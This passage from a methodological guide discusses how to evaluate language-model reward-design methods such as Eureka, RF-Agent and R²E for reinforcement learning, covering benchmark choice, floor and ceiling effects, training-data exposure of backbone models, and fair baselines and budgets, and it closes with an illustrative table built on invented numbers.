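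In the Eureka collection, observation size and the type of fitness function vary together. All twenty Bi-DexHands tasks have at least 398 numbers in the observation and a fitness function that checks for success. The nine IsaacGym tasks have at most 211 numbers, and only one of them has a plain success check. Ma and colleagues report much greater gains on the "high-dimensional" two-handed tasks, but the observation size, the type of fitness function and the benchmark all change at once, so the comparison can't show which of them explains the greater gains. A small task with a sparse reward, such as DoorKey, would help to separate these factors.

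### Fixing the list and holding some environments back

The list of environments should be final before the first comparison runs. Patterson and colleagues warn against running an experiment without a hypothesis and then changing the performance measure, and possibly the environments, until one's own algorithm wins. They also say that more environments are not automatically better, and advise authors to have a reason for each one they add. Writing down the list in advance, with a reason for each environment, addresses both concerns if the author reports all the results, including the losses.

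A list of environments can still mislead if the reasons for choosing them all favor the same kind of task. Patterson and colleagues describe how researchers concentrated on the Atari games that were hardest to explore, where methods that reward an agent for visiting rarely seen states looked good. Taïga and colleagues later found that simple agents that occasionally act at random did better across the whole Atari suite. A reward-design paper that tests only sparse, multi-stage tasks is open to the same objection, unless it limits its claim to such tasks.

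Some environments should play no part in development. A researcher who watches a method fail on a task, adds a line to the prompt and runs it again has fitted the prompt to that task, even without training any network. The prompt that Gao and colleagues give to all the methods they compare includes a tip to add a bonus for reaching the goal state. Readers cannot tell whether this sensible tip came from general experience or from watching earlier runs fail on the same benchmarks.

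The remedy is to write prompts and choose settings on one group of environments, then run the finished method on another group and publish the results regardless of the outcome. The two groups should contain different families of tasks, because a fourth door task tests little that is new if three others were used for development. Wang and colleagues' alarm misfired on Hopper because Hopper has no success criterion, and they would have missed this fault if every held-out task had been another grid world.

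Researchers can also end up tailoring an environment to their method. Patterson and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that DQN, a standard learning algorithm, does poorly at swinging up a pendulum. The researcher adds episode cutoffs and random starting positions to make learning feasible. The new task may favor DQN over algorithms the researcher didn't have in mind. A designer does much the same by renaming variables or adding comments until a language model can use the variables.

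### Tasks that every method solves, or none

A task has a ceiling effect when the methods all score near the maximum, and a floor effect when they all score near the minimum. Either way, the scores are close together, so comparing them reveals little about which method is better.

Anymal, an IsaacGym task in which a four-legged robot has to follow target velocities, has a clear ceiling because the hand-written reward leaves almost no room for improvement. The fitness is minus the tracking error, so a perfect robot scores zero. In *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the sparse reward reached −1.9619, the hand-written reward reached −0.0232, and the four language-model methods scored between −0.0249 and −0.0135. The methods' human-normalised scores therefore ranged from 0.999 to 1.005, while a perfect robot would score 1.012.

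A benchmark task can also reach its ceiling as methods improve. On FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm opens a cabinet, Chang and colleagues' method R²E averaged 1.0000 with no spread between runs, while the three methods compared with it averaged between 0.38 and 0.82. The task separated R²E from the others, but a later method can at best tie with it.

In the thirteen-environment study by Wang and colleagues, two tasks showed floor effects. On MultiRoom-N6 and BlockedUnlockPickup, every condition, including the hand-written reward, succeeded less than 1% of the time. Including these tasks lowers the average gain from refinement over one-shot rewards, which was 16.1 points across all nine grid tasks and 20.7 points across the other seven. Someone who expects to meet some tasks where every method fails may prefer the lower figure as a forecast, but such tasks provide almost no evidence for ranking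 the two methods.

A short pilot can find most floors and ceilings before the main experiment. The author trains on the sparse reward, on the hand-written reward and on the rewards from one baseline that takes little compute, such as a single request to the language model. The author leaves the new method out of the pilot because, after seeing its scores, they could drop the tasks on which it does badly and call them uninformative. A rule set in advance might flag a task as a floor when the success rate is below 2% in all three conditions, and as a ceiling when it is above 95% with the sparse reward alone.

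Three pilot runs are too few to establish a floor. If a baseline produces a working reward in 20% of its design runs, three runs will all fail with probability 0.8³, or 51%. With ten runs, the probability falls to 11%.

The pilot also has to use the same backbone model as the main experiment, because a task can reveal differences between methods with one model but not with another. Gao and colleagues compared their method, RF-Agent, with Eureka and REvolve on Anymal. With GPT-4o, all three scored −0.01. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent again scored −0.01, but Eureka scored −0.67 and REvolve −0.80.

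A pilot is needed to find out which tasks are hard for automated methods, because these can differ from the tasks that are hard for human reward designers. Gao and colleagues divided ten Bi-DexHands tasks into easy and hard ones according to how well the hand-written rewards worked. On some of the easy tasks, such as stacking blocks and twisting off a bottle cap, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the success rate of the hand-written rewards. On the hard tasks, such as those with kettles and doors, the language-model methods all did well.

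Adjusting a flagged task is often better than dropping it. DoorKey-5×5 is at its ceiling without any shaping, but the larger DoorKey-8×8 is not. Longer training may raise scores on a task that is at the floor. An easy task can also be kept to check whether a method's rewards harm performance, as one-shot rewards may have done on DoorKey-5×5. A few tasks on which every baseline fails are worth including too. Lee and colleagues report that only RDA succeeded on PlugCharger, where a robot arm has to insert a charger, and that task could well have been removed after a strict pilot.

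### The suites in use

Most of the recent methods in the table below use all or part of the two benchmarks from the Eureka paper. One example is CoUR (Mo, 2026, *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*), which scores the parts of a reward function for ambiguity and tunes each part separately.

| Method | Source | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Ma and colleagues | 9 IsaacGym, 20 Bi-DexHands |
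| CoUR | Mo | 9 IsaacGym, 20 Bi-DexHands |
| RF-Agent | Gao and colleagues | 7 IsaacGym, 10 Bi-DexHands |
| R²E | Chang and colleagues | 6 IsaacGym, 8 Bi-DexHands |
| LEARN-Opt | Cardenoso and Caarls | 5 IsaacLab |
| RDA | Lee and colleagues | 12 ManiSkill, 4 HumanoidBench |

Reusing tasks is useful because the hand-written rewards already exist and readers can compare new results with old ones. But a field that keeps using the same tasks will gradually fit its methods to them, even if every paper is careful. Patterson and colleagues describe how this happens when reviewers demand a clear improvement on a familiar benchmark. Authors then tune their algorithms for ever smaller gains, and the tuning may not help on other tasks.

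RF-Agent's seven IsaacGym tasks are Eureka's nine without Cartpole and BallBalance. Ma and colleagues had found that even the template method L2R was comparable to Eureka on those two, so the omission probably removes tasks too easy to distinguish the methods. R²E's six tasks are RF-Agent's seven without Humanoid. Both groups call their IsaacGym selection "representative", but a reader could not derive either list from that description.

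Selecting which tasks to report can make one method look better than another that is equally good. Suppose that methods A and B are equally good on average, and that A's advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. An author who ran twenty tasks and published the ten most favorable to A would report an advantage of about 15 points. Nothing suggests that either group did this, and there are honest reasons to run fewer tasks. Gao and colleagues allowed each method 512 candidate rewards per Bi-DexHands task, which requires a lot of training. Choosing tasks by a rule stated in advance, or at random from the full list, would save just as much compute and remove any doubt about whether they were selected for their results.

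### How many cases are twenty tasks?

All twenty Bi-DexHands tasks use the same pair of simulated hands, and they overlap in other ways. Ten have the same number of observations (417) and actions (52). Four involve doors, and three of those share one line of success code. Five involve passing or throwing objects from hand to hand. Two of these, CatchOver2Underarm and TwoCatchUnderarm, have official descriptions that differ only in the task name, so a language model receives nearly the same instructions for both.

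The usual formula for related measurements gives a sense of what this costs. Let *ρ* be the correlation between A's advantage over B on one task of a suite and its advantage on another, in a wider population that includes many suites. Averaging *n* tasks from one suite is then as informative about that population as averaging this many independent tasks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

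Twenty tasks in one suite are equivalent to 6.9 independent cases if the correlation *ρ* between tasks is 0.1, 3.0 if it is 0.3, and 1.9 if it is 0.5. Adding tasks to the suite soon helps very little, because the number of independent cases cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. Spreading the same twenty tasks evenly over four unrelated suites gives 9.1 independent cases at a correlation of 0.3, about three times as many as a single suite.

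Results from one suite are not enough to estimate *ρ*, just as results from one environment are not enough to estimate the variation between environments. If a method benefits from something that all twenty tasks share, such as the way Bi-DexHands names its variables, that benefit looks like part of the general effect. The correlation is probably well below 1, since pouring water and opening scissors need different rewards, and Eureka did well on some of Gao and colleagues' tasks and badly on others. But even a modest correlation makes the twenty tasks equivalent to far fewer than twenty independent ones. This problem doesn't affect claims that are only about the average over these twenty named tasks.

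### What the backbone model has already seen

Ma and colleagues also considered their benchmarks a good test because GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about them from the internet. Its training data ended in September 2021, and both benchmarks came out at about that time or later. The argument is good for Bi-DexHands, which dates from 2022, but weaker for IsaacGym. Although that simulator was new, Ma and colleagues concede in an appendix that many of its tasks were already widely used. The argument fails for their extra test on the MuJoCo Humanoid, which belongs to a collection that OpenAI released in 2016.

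The argument does not apply to later backbone models. Gao and colleagues used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max. By then the hand-written rewards were public, and so was the Eureka paper, which includes several of its own reward functions in full. Any of these later models may have trained on this material, and outsiders can't establish whether it did.

The prompts make it easy for a model to recall rewards it saw in training. For Ant, the prompt that Gao and colleagues print includes the task's name and the original class name along with the code. A model that remembers a good reward for Ant could reproduce it on the first attempt, leaving little room for improvement, so the search that follows would seem to add little. If all methods use the same model, prior exposure may help them about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. But it could still distort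 a comparison with the hand-written reward or a forecast for a new task.

Prior knowledge is a concern when it works only for the benchmark. General knowledge is not, because it also applies to new tasks. For example, a model trained on thousands of robotics papers has learned that a running robot needs a reward for forward speed, and this is useful for other running robots too.

Ma and colleagues checked whether Eureka was rewriting human rewards in a different style. They computed Eureka's reward and the hand-written reward at every step of a training run and correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and a few were negative even though Eureka's reward worked much better. This is decent evidence against plain copying, but the correlation was higher on the simpler and more common tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are closer to optimal on those tasks, so a good reward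 has to resemble them. A model that had memorized the common tasks better would produce the same pattern.

A more direct test is to give the model only the task's name and ask for the benchmark's official reward. If the answer reproduces arbitrary constants from the published code, the model has seen that code. Failure to reproduce them is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can draw on code it has seen without being able to recite it.

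An evaluator can alter benchmark tasks to measure how much prior exposure to them helps a method. The mildest alteration changes the names but not the physics. The new names must still be descriptive, because replacing `fingertip_pos` with `x17` would also remove information that any reward designer needs. A stronger alteration changes the goal, for instance by asking Ant to run sideways at a set speed. This may make the task harder regardless of exposure, so the evaluator also needs a reference reward that a person has adapted to the new goal. Suppose a method falls from 90% to 60% success while the adapted reward falls from 90% to 80%. Recall of the original task is one possible explanation for the method's additional 20-point drop.

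Gao and colleagues modified two control tasks to test the methods outside familiar conditions. This is the right kind of test, but two tasks are too few to support a general estimate. Entirely new tasks are better still and need not take much work to build. For the pen-spinning demonstration, Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in an existing environment with an unused pen model from the IsaacGym repository. However, a new task has no established hand-written reward, so someone has to write and tune one before the comparison is very informative.

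### Small tasks that isolate one fault

It is rarely clear why a method scores poorly on a realistic benchmark. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a suite of very small environments for testing methods that learn rewards or policies from human data. Each environment tests one ability or known fault (isolation) and is as simple as possible, so that many runs take little compute (parsimony). Together, the environments span many kinds of problem (coverage). They compare the tasks to software unit tests.

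In RiskyPath, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route in two steps, or take a shortcut that leads with equal chances to the goal or to a state worth −100. The shortcut has a very poor average return, but algorithms that assume a demonstrator can choose which outcome occurs may rate it highly. Branching tests exploration by rewarding the agent only if it makes ten correct choices in a row between two options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and changing the length of the path adjusts the difficulty precisely. Other tasks add irrelevant noise to the observation, or start the learner in a place that the demonstrator never visited.

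The most striking result came from a pair of tasks called EarlyTerm, in which the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should continue. In the other every step earns −1, so it should stop. Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly give the final state a value of zero, which biases the agent toward continuing if the learned reward is positive everywhere and toward stopping if it is negative everywhere.

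Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that learns to imitate demonstrations. Two matched the expert when the right behavior was to continue and did worse than random when it was to stop. The third had the opposite bias. On the Gym version of Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, a bias toward long episodes could easily look like skill at hopping.

They also examined an implementation of preference-based learning. It did poorly on Branching, and its results varied widely between seeds. They attribute this to the method comparing attempts from a policy that is still being trained on the current reward estimate. If the policy happens to reach a good but unfamiliar state, the estimate there is more or less random, so training may steer the policy away before the method gets the comparisons that would correct the error.

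The three modifications that followed from this diagnosis were slower policy training, occasional random actions and a bonus for unusual behavior. All three improved results on Branching. Random actions gave the most stable results across the suite. The bonus did badly on two tasks with large state spaces, probably because the agent explored too much. A single average over complex environments would not have separated these effects.

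Some of these tasks would be too easy for a language model that reads source code. One task is to identify which half of a list of numbers has the larger sum, so its description is practically the reward function. EarlyTerm transfers better to reward design. If the reward is the negative distance to a target and the episode ends when the robot falls, falling early can be the best policy. A suite for reward design could add faults already seen in practice, such as a bonus that an agent can collect by walking in circles.

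Freire and colleagues expect diagnostic tasks with good coverage to give confidence about performance on general tasks. That confidence is justified only for the faults the designers thought to include, so diagnostic tasks should supplement realistic benchmarks, not replace them. Their scores should also be left out of the benchmark average, because the tasks represent particular problems rather than a population of tasks.

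### When the benchmark changes

A benchmark can change while keeping its name. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, began in 1990 with continuous actions and a special reward at the goal. Patterson and colleagues recount that Sutton and Barto later changed the shape of the hill, made the actions discrete and set the reward to −1 per step. That version was standard for more than twenty years. OpenAI Gym then ended every episode after 200 steps, whereas Patterson and colleagues recommend a limit of at least 10,000. With the 200-step limit, no score can fall below −200, so a policy that needs 250 steps gets the same score as one that needs 5,000.

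The suites for reward design are changing too. NVIDIA has deprecated IsaacGym in favor of IsaacLab, and Meta-World has had more than one version of its hand-written rewards. Revising a hand-written reward is especially problematic because that reward defines a score of 1 on the human-normalised scale, so a method's score can rise or fall even if its own rewards are no better or worse.

Results can differ even between papers that report using the same simulator. On IsaacGym's Ant, the sparse reward scored 0.14 ± 0.05 in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 1.0000 ± 0.0000 in Chang and colleagues'. On Quadcopter, it scored −1.35 and −0.34 respectively. These runs use no language model, so the differences must come from the software, the training settings or the measurement method. They also affect normalised scores. A policy with a fitness of −0.03 on Quadcopter gets a normalised score of 1.04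 with Gao and colleagues' reference values and 1.24 with Chang and colleagues'.

An author should therefore retrain policies on the sparse and hand-written rewards in the same installation as the new method, rather than copy their scores from an earlier paper. Publishing the exact simulator version, task code, episode limit and training settings lets the next author check whether a task with the same name is the same task.

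## Setting up a fair comparison with language-model baselines

A search method such as Eureka combines a language model's knowledge of the task, many attempts, selection by the fitness function, feedback between rounds and extensive training. Any of these could explain a good score. A baseline is a simpler procedure that leaves out some of them, and the comparison is fair if the two procedures differ only in the part that the author claims is better. Suppose a method reaches 90% success, compared with 5% for the sparse reward. If the best result from 80 independent requests to the same model also reaches 90%, feedback between rounds has not improved the score.

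### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | Explanation that a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward | The learner could have solved the task without shaping |
| Sparse or default reward, with the whole training budget | The gain comes from longer training |
| General exploration bonus | Any encouragement to explore would have worked as well |
| Hand-written reward | A person's existing reward is already as good |
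| One request to the language model | The model writes an equally good reward at the first attempt |
| Best of *N* requests, without feedback | The gain comes from trying many rewards and keeping the best |
| Current search method | An existing method does as well on the same budget |

Best of *N* is the baseline that matters most for a search method, and an author can easily make it too weak. If one request yields a working reward with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* requests does so is

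$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each request to a language model independently has a 5% chance of producing a working reward, the chance of getting at least one is 56% for 16 requests and 98% for 80. A method that trains 80 candidates therefore has to beat a baseline that is almost certain to find a working reward without any feedback.

Ma and colleagues found that 32 first attempts did worse than two ordinary rounds of Eureka, and they conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable for Eureka's final performance. But the full search trains 80 candidates, so that conclusion needs a comparison with 80 first attempts, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

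The strength of a hand-written reward depends on who wrote it and how long they spent. IsaacGym's rewards were written by the benchmark's designers. MiniGrid has only sparse rewards, so someone had to write the shaped ones that Wang and colleagues used. On KeyCorridor, that hand-written reward did no better than the reward from a single request to the language model, and far worse than the refined rewards. A person who had also watched three trial runs and revised the reward after each might have done much better. Authors should report how many trial runs the human designer had, just as they report how many candidates a program may generate.

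### Counting the budget

Sun and colleagues' table of query counts for CARD and Eureka also lists L2R and Text2Reward, with one query and zero iterations each. The rows seem to count iterations differently. L2R's single attempt counts as zero iterations, so an iteration there means a revision, whereas Eureka's five iterations include its first batch. A table of total queries, 80 for Eureka and two or three for CARD, would avoid the ambiguity.

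Running each method at its own default budget shows practitioners what results to expect from that budget. But it favors the method with the larger default, and it can't show which method searches better. If CARD matched Eureka with a small fraction of the queries, that would be strong evidence for CARD. If CARD lost, it might only be because it stopped earlier. Showing that one method searches better requires comparing them at equal budgets, preferably of several sizes. Gao and colleagues do this by plotting the best score so far against the number of candidates generated.

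Even with equal totals, an author has to decide how to divide the baseline's candidates into rounds and separate searches. Gao and colleagues kept Eureka's default of 16 candidates per round, so their limit of 512 candidates on the two-handed tasks gives 32 rounds if they ran a single search. Ma and colleagues used only five rounds and then restarted. Restarting may help because, as Chang and colleagues point out, each round of Eureka revises the best reward from the round before, so after one bad round the search continues from a worse reward. Eureka still outputs the best reward found in any round. Six separate searches of 80 candidates might therefore serve Eureka better than one search of 512. An author could try both on the development environments and use the better one for the comparison.

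Methods with the same candidate budget can train different numbers of policies because they handle crashes differently. Eureka loses a candidate whose code fails to run. RF-Agent sends the error message back to the language model and asks for a repair, and CARD discards the code and requests a new version. If a quarter of all first drafts crashed, a budget of 80 candidates would give Eureka 60 trained policies and RF-Agent up to 80. Repair is a legitimate part of a method, but readers need to know how many candidates were requested and how many policies were trained to see where an advantage comes from.

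Methods that generate the same number of candidates can also differ in how much text they send the model. On Ant, RF-Agent sent about three times as much as Eureka. The extra text hardly affects the budget, because it added 14 cents to a search that took about nine hours on four graphics cards.

### Model, information and human help

All methods in a comparison should call the same dated version of the same backbone model. Copying Eureka's published scores into a new table favors the new method, because those scores come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Eureka's performance fell when Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5, although it still matched or exceeded the hand-written rewards on most IsaacGym tasks.

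Using the same model for every method removes the largest difference, but that model may still suit one method better. A method that fills its prompts with earlier rewards and training results needs a model that can use them. Researchers also tend to adjust their prompts for one particular model. Repeating the comparison with a second backbone model, preferably one that nobody used during development, is a good check on both problems.

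The methods also differ in what they show the model. Eureka's prompt includes the trimmed source code of the environment. Sun and colleagues give CARD a compact description written as Python classes, which they adapted from Text2Reward. Wang and colleagues use a plain English description and a list of available fields. A person has to prepare such descriptions and select the variables that seem relevant, which helps the method that receives them.

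However, authors cannot assume that giving a baseline more information is harmless. Wang and colleagues' interface includes short messages about events, such as the agent picking up a key. When they removed these messages, average success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, with five runs in each condition, while success on DoorKey-8×8 changed by only 2.2 points. They suggest that messages about irrelevant objects led the model to write overly specific rewards. Results on KeyCorridor vary so much between runs that chance may also have contributed.

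Language-model baselines differ in their access to the fitness function, a difference that is easy to overlook. Eureka uses the function for both selection and feedback. CARD's preference check needs a record of which attempts succeeded, although Sun and colleagues describe it as needing no ground-truth reward. On a task where the fitness function is a success test, that record contains the same information as the function. LEARN-Opt derives its own performance measures, which puts it at a disadvantage against a version of Eureka that can query the true fitness function. A fair comparison would include two versions of Eureka, one with the true fitness function and one restricted to the derived measures.

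Human help can also change a method's results considerably. Ma and colleagues replaced the output of Eureka's first round with the benchmark's hand-written reward. On all the two-handed tasks they selected for this test, the search then produced a better reward than either ordinary Eureka or the human designers had. A method that starts with a hand-written reward has an advantage over one that starts without it.

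Removing human help also changes a method. The published version of REvolve evolves rewards using feedback from people. Gao and colleagues replaced this feedback with the automatic training summaries that Eureka and RF-Agent receive, and they had to reimplement the method for IsaacGym and Bi-DexHands, where nobody had tested it. This makes the comparison fair among automatic methods, but it does not measure how well REvolve works with people, so tables should label the baseline "REvolve with automatic feedback".

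### Eureka against L2R and the human rewards

The original Eureka comparison contains choices that favor each side. L2R needs ready-made reward terms, so Ma and colleagues supplied them for their tasks, using components of the benchmarks' hand-written rewards where possible. This favors L2R, because experts had already found those components useful and Eureka had no access to them.

Eureka used 80 candidates per run, while L2R used 16. But Ma and colleagues also compared the two after Eureka's first round, when each had used 16, and Eureka was already ahead. Its larger budget therefore does not explain why it outperformed L2R.

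The quality of the templates might have affected the result. Ma and colleagues modeled them on the original L2R templates, but someone developing L2R for these robots would probably have noticed that the three-line humanoid reward failed and added more terms. The experiment is good evidence that free-form code beats these particular templates, but weaker evidence that it beats templates in general.

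Ma and colleagues trained every policy with the benchmarks' own PPO settings, which had been tuned to make the official human-written rewards work well. This favors the human rewards, which makes Eureka's wins more convincing. However, Eureka's search ran under the same settings, so it could select rewards that happened to suit those settings.

Selection gives Eureka a clearer advantage. Eureka generated many rewards and kept the one that scored highest on the fitness function used for the comparison, while the hand-written reward was used unchanged. Its designers may not have been trying to maximize that function. For example, the Gym Hopper's hand-written reward penalizes large torques. If the fitness function measures only forward speed, a reward without that penalty may score higher.

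A tuned version of the hand-written reward would be a stronger baseline. An evaluator could draw 80 random variations of its coefficients, train a policy on each and keep the best by the fitness function. If Eureka still won, its advantage would come from the language model's code and not just from the search. None of Ma and colleagues' three baselines (L2R, the human rewards and the sparse rewards) is tuned this way. Their experiment that started from the human rewards comes closest. It suggests that those rewards could be improved, but it used the language model to improve them.

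### The same baseline in different papers

Several groups have since run Eureka on the same IsaacGym tasks, so we can see how much a baseline's score depends on the setup. The table gives Eureka's average fitness in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, next to that of the hand-written reward in the same paper. Higher is better throughout.

| Task | Hand-written (Gao) | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini (Gao) | Eureka, GPT-4o (Gao) | Hand-written (Chang) | Eureka, Qwen3-Max (Chang) |
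|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 6.59 |
| Anymal | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Humanoid | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 | not run | not run |
| Quadcopter | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| AllegroHand | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.55 | 11.37 | 19.24 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| ShadowHand | 8.56 | 10.81 | 12.27 | 6.94 | 4.93 |

On Humanoid, Eureka scores 3.29 with GPT-4o-mini, barely above the sparse reward's 3.01. With GPT-4o it scores 5.44, which closes 84% of the gap between the sparse reward and the hand-written one. RF-Agent scores 5.91 with GPT-4o-mini and 6.37 with GPT-4o, so its lead over Eureka shrinks from 2.62 to 0.93 with the larger model. A paper that used only GPT-4o-mini would have reported a lead nearly three times as large as one that used only GPT-4o.

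The effect of changing the language model also depends on the task. On FrankaCabinet, switching to GPT-4o raises the score from complete failure to well above that of the hand-written reward. On ShadowHand, the same switch adds only 1.46 to a score that was already good. An author therefore can't correct an old baseline score for a newer model by adding a fixed amount.

The ranking of two baselines can also reverse between papers, as it did on ShadowHand. Gao and colleagues, using GPT-4o, found Eureka well ahead of REvolve (12.27 to 9.02), while Chang and colleagues, using Qwen3-Max, found REvolve ahead (8.16 to 4.93). Someone who read only one of these papers would be confident about which method designs better rewards for this hand, but their answer would depend on which paper they read.

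Something besides the backbone model probably contributes to the disagreement. The hand-written reward involves no language model, yet it scored 8.56 in one paper and 6.94 in the other, a gap of about two standard errors. The disagreement remains after rescaling by the hand-written reward's score, since Eureka scored 43% above it in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 29% below it in Chang and colleagues'. Luck in the search may also matter. Both groups trained five policies on each finished reward, and the spread across those policies does not include variation between searches.

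These re-runs are also partial reproductions of Eureka by groups promoting competing methods. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka matched or beat the hand-written rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks. In the re-runs, going by averages alone, Eureka beat the hand-written rewards on five of seven tasks with GPT-4o, four of six with Qwen3-Max (with Anymal nearly tied) and three of seven with GPT-4o-mini. The original result mostly holds with a capable model, though not on every task.

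Cardenoso and Caarls re-ran Eureka with 8 candidates per round instead of 16, a small backbone model, and IsaacLab instead of IsaacGym. The smaller batch and the small model both weaken Eureka. Such a re-run can be a fair baseline for a method that works under the same restrictions, but its scores do not represent Eureka at full strength, so any table should list the three changes next to Eureka's name.

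Because baseline scores vary this much, readers cannot rank new methods by comparing their margins across papers. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that keeps successful reward terms in a pool and builds new reward functions from them. They tested it on 17 tasks against RF-Agent and Eureka (with the original 80 candidates), but not against R²E, and report average gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. Both MLREF and R²E beat RF-Agent in their own papers, but the two margins would be comparable only if RF-Agent performed equally well in both. On ShadowHand, RF-Agent scored 14.09 with GPT-4o in its own paper and 7.97 in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so ranking MLREF and R²E requires running both in the same installation.

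Evidence on newer backbone models is limited. Wang and colleagues' small trial included Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, none of which is still among the strongest models. It suggested that one-shot rewards are unreliable with more than one model and that refinement can help with several. The trial did not include Eureka or another large search. If stronger models write a good reward on the first request more often, a search has less room for improvement. When a new model comes out, authors should therefore rerun the one-request baseline first, which also requires the least computation.

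### Controls for a refinement method

Wang and colleagues did not compare their refinement method with Eureka on shared tasks, but tested several simpler explanations for its success. The table shows results for the two grid tasks where refinement helped most. The training attempts include the trial runs used to test candidate rewards.

| Condition | Training attempts | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
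|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 3,000 | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| No shaping, longer training | 4,500 | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot | 3,000 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One-shot, longer training | 4,500 | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of 3 | 4,500 | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision from metrics only | up to 4,500 | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with a static failure list | up to 4,500 | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full refinement | up to 4,500 | 97.6% | 86.7% |

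Longer training made no difference on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor it raised the one-shot average by 23.6 points, which cut refinement's lead from 55.5 points to 31.9. Wang and colleagues' main significance test for this pair uses the larger, unmatched difference. One-shot results on KeyCorridor vary widely, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but the matched comparison is fairer.

In the metrics-only condition, the language model received the success rate and average reward from each trial run and was asked to improve the reward function, but it was not given a description of what might have gone wrong. Success on KeyCorridor was no higher than without any shaping, so a second or third chance to write the reward does not by itself explain the gains.

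The static failure list adds three fixed warnings to those numbers, against giving bonuses for every step, confusing the action numbers, and making the bonuses too small, but no diagnosis of the current run. Adding the list recovered much of the loss. The full method remained ahead by 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but both 95% intervals include zero. On DoorKey, a single run that ended at 1% accounts for nearly the whole gap, since the other nine averaged about 97%.

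Much of the method's advantage may come from three warnings that people wrote after studying failed rewards, rather than from the program that diagnoses each run. The warnings are human help, and another method could use them just as well. A useful further control would include the same warnings in the first request and then take the best of three.

Best of 3 is a strong baseline even without the list. It requests three rewards independently, tests each in a trial run of 500 attempts and trains fully on the most successful one. It came within about 5 points of refinement on DoorKey and tied with it at 24.3% on UnlockPickup. The 26.6-point difference on KeyCorridor is large, but its interval also includes zero.

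The KeyCorridor result also calls for caution. Wang and colleagues re-ran the unchanged refinement method there as the reference condition for four smaller experiments, with three to five runs each. It averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%, all well below the headline figure. Pooling these runs with the original ten gives about 67%, which is slightly below the result with the static list and not far above best of 3, but still well above metrics-only revision.

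Training can be matched by total attempts or by the number the final agent learned from, and on Hopper the choice affects the comparison. With 1,600 total attempts each, the default reward reached a return of 882 and refinement with the original diagnostics reached 525. But refinement used 600 of its attempts for trial runs and discarded the resulting policies, so its final agent learned from only 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, the default reward had reached 453, which is not clearly different from 525.

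A comparison of reward functions should give each policy the same amount of final training. To judge whether reward design was worth the time, the comparison should instead equalize total training, including any used during reward design. On Hopper, the refined reward was not clearly better, and the time would have been better spent on ordinary training.

The last control is tuning the baselines. Random Network Distillation (RND) is a general exploration method that gives the agent a bonus for observations on which a neural network makes large prediction errors, a sign that they are unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues first set the coefficient that scales this bonus to 0.1 everywhere. On DoorKey-5×5, the agent then succeeded only 13.2% of the time, against 99.8% with no bonus. After reviewers objected, they tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which gave success rates of 100%, 14.8% and 4.5%.

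The first result reflected a badly chosen coefficient. On DoorKey-8×8, however, RND stayed below 1% with all three values, so the original conclusion holds there, at least for this small range. On LavaGap, even the untuned bonus reached 85.5%, compared with 88.8% for refinement and 63.6% for the hand-written reward, so refinement's success there may owe little to knowledge of the task. A baseline should be tried with at least as many settings as the proposed method was during development, on the same development environments.

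### A filled-in comparison table

The table below shows how an author might report a comparison on three tasks, using invented numbers. Every language-model row uses the same dated version of the backbone model, the same trimmed source code and the same task descriptions. All policies train with PPO at the benchmark's settings, which favors the hand-written reward. Each training run takes 50 million steps, except in the row with extra training. Each success rate is the average of ten complete repetitions of the procedure, with a standard error of about 4 points.

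| Condition | Candidates trained | Total steps (millions) | Use of the fitness function | Human help | Drawer | Handover | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0 | 50 | As the reward | None | 3% | 0% | 41% |
| Sparse reward, extra training | 0 | 4,050 | As the reward | None | 22% | 0% | 83% |
| Hand-written reward | 0 | 50 | None | Whole reward | 71% | 34% | 78% |
| One request | 0 | 50 | None | Task description | 30% | 5% | 52% |
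| Best of 80 | 80 | 4,050 | Selection | Task description | 74% | 18% | 80% |
| Eureka, 5 rounds of 16 | 80 | 4,050 | Selection, feedback | Task description | 76% | 29% | 79% |
| RF-Agent | 80 | 4,050 | Selection, feedback | Task description | 79% | 41% | 81% |
| New method | 80 | 4,050 | Selection, feedback | Task description | 78% | 57% | 82% |

The new method's average lead over best of 80 is 15 points, and nearly all of it comes from Handover. On Drawer, none of the search methods measurably improves on making many attempts and choosing among them with a fitness function. On Stairs, the sparse reward does equally well when trained for the same number of steps, so the task needed more training rather than a better reward.

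On Handover, the new method leads RF-Agent by 16 points, or about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Extra training, a single request and best of 80 all score far lower. All the search methods use the same model, information and budget, so it is reasonable to credit the new search procedure with the gain on this task.

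## Repeating runs, choosing the final reward and paying for it

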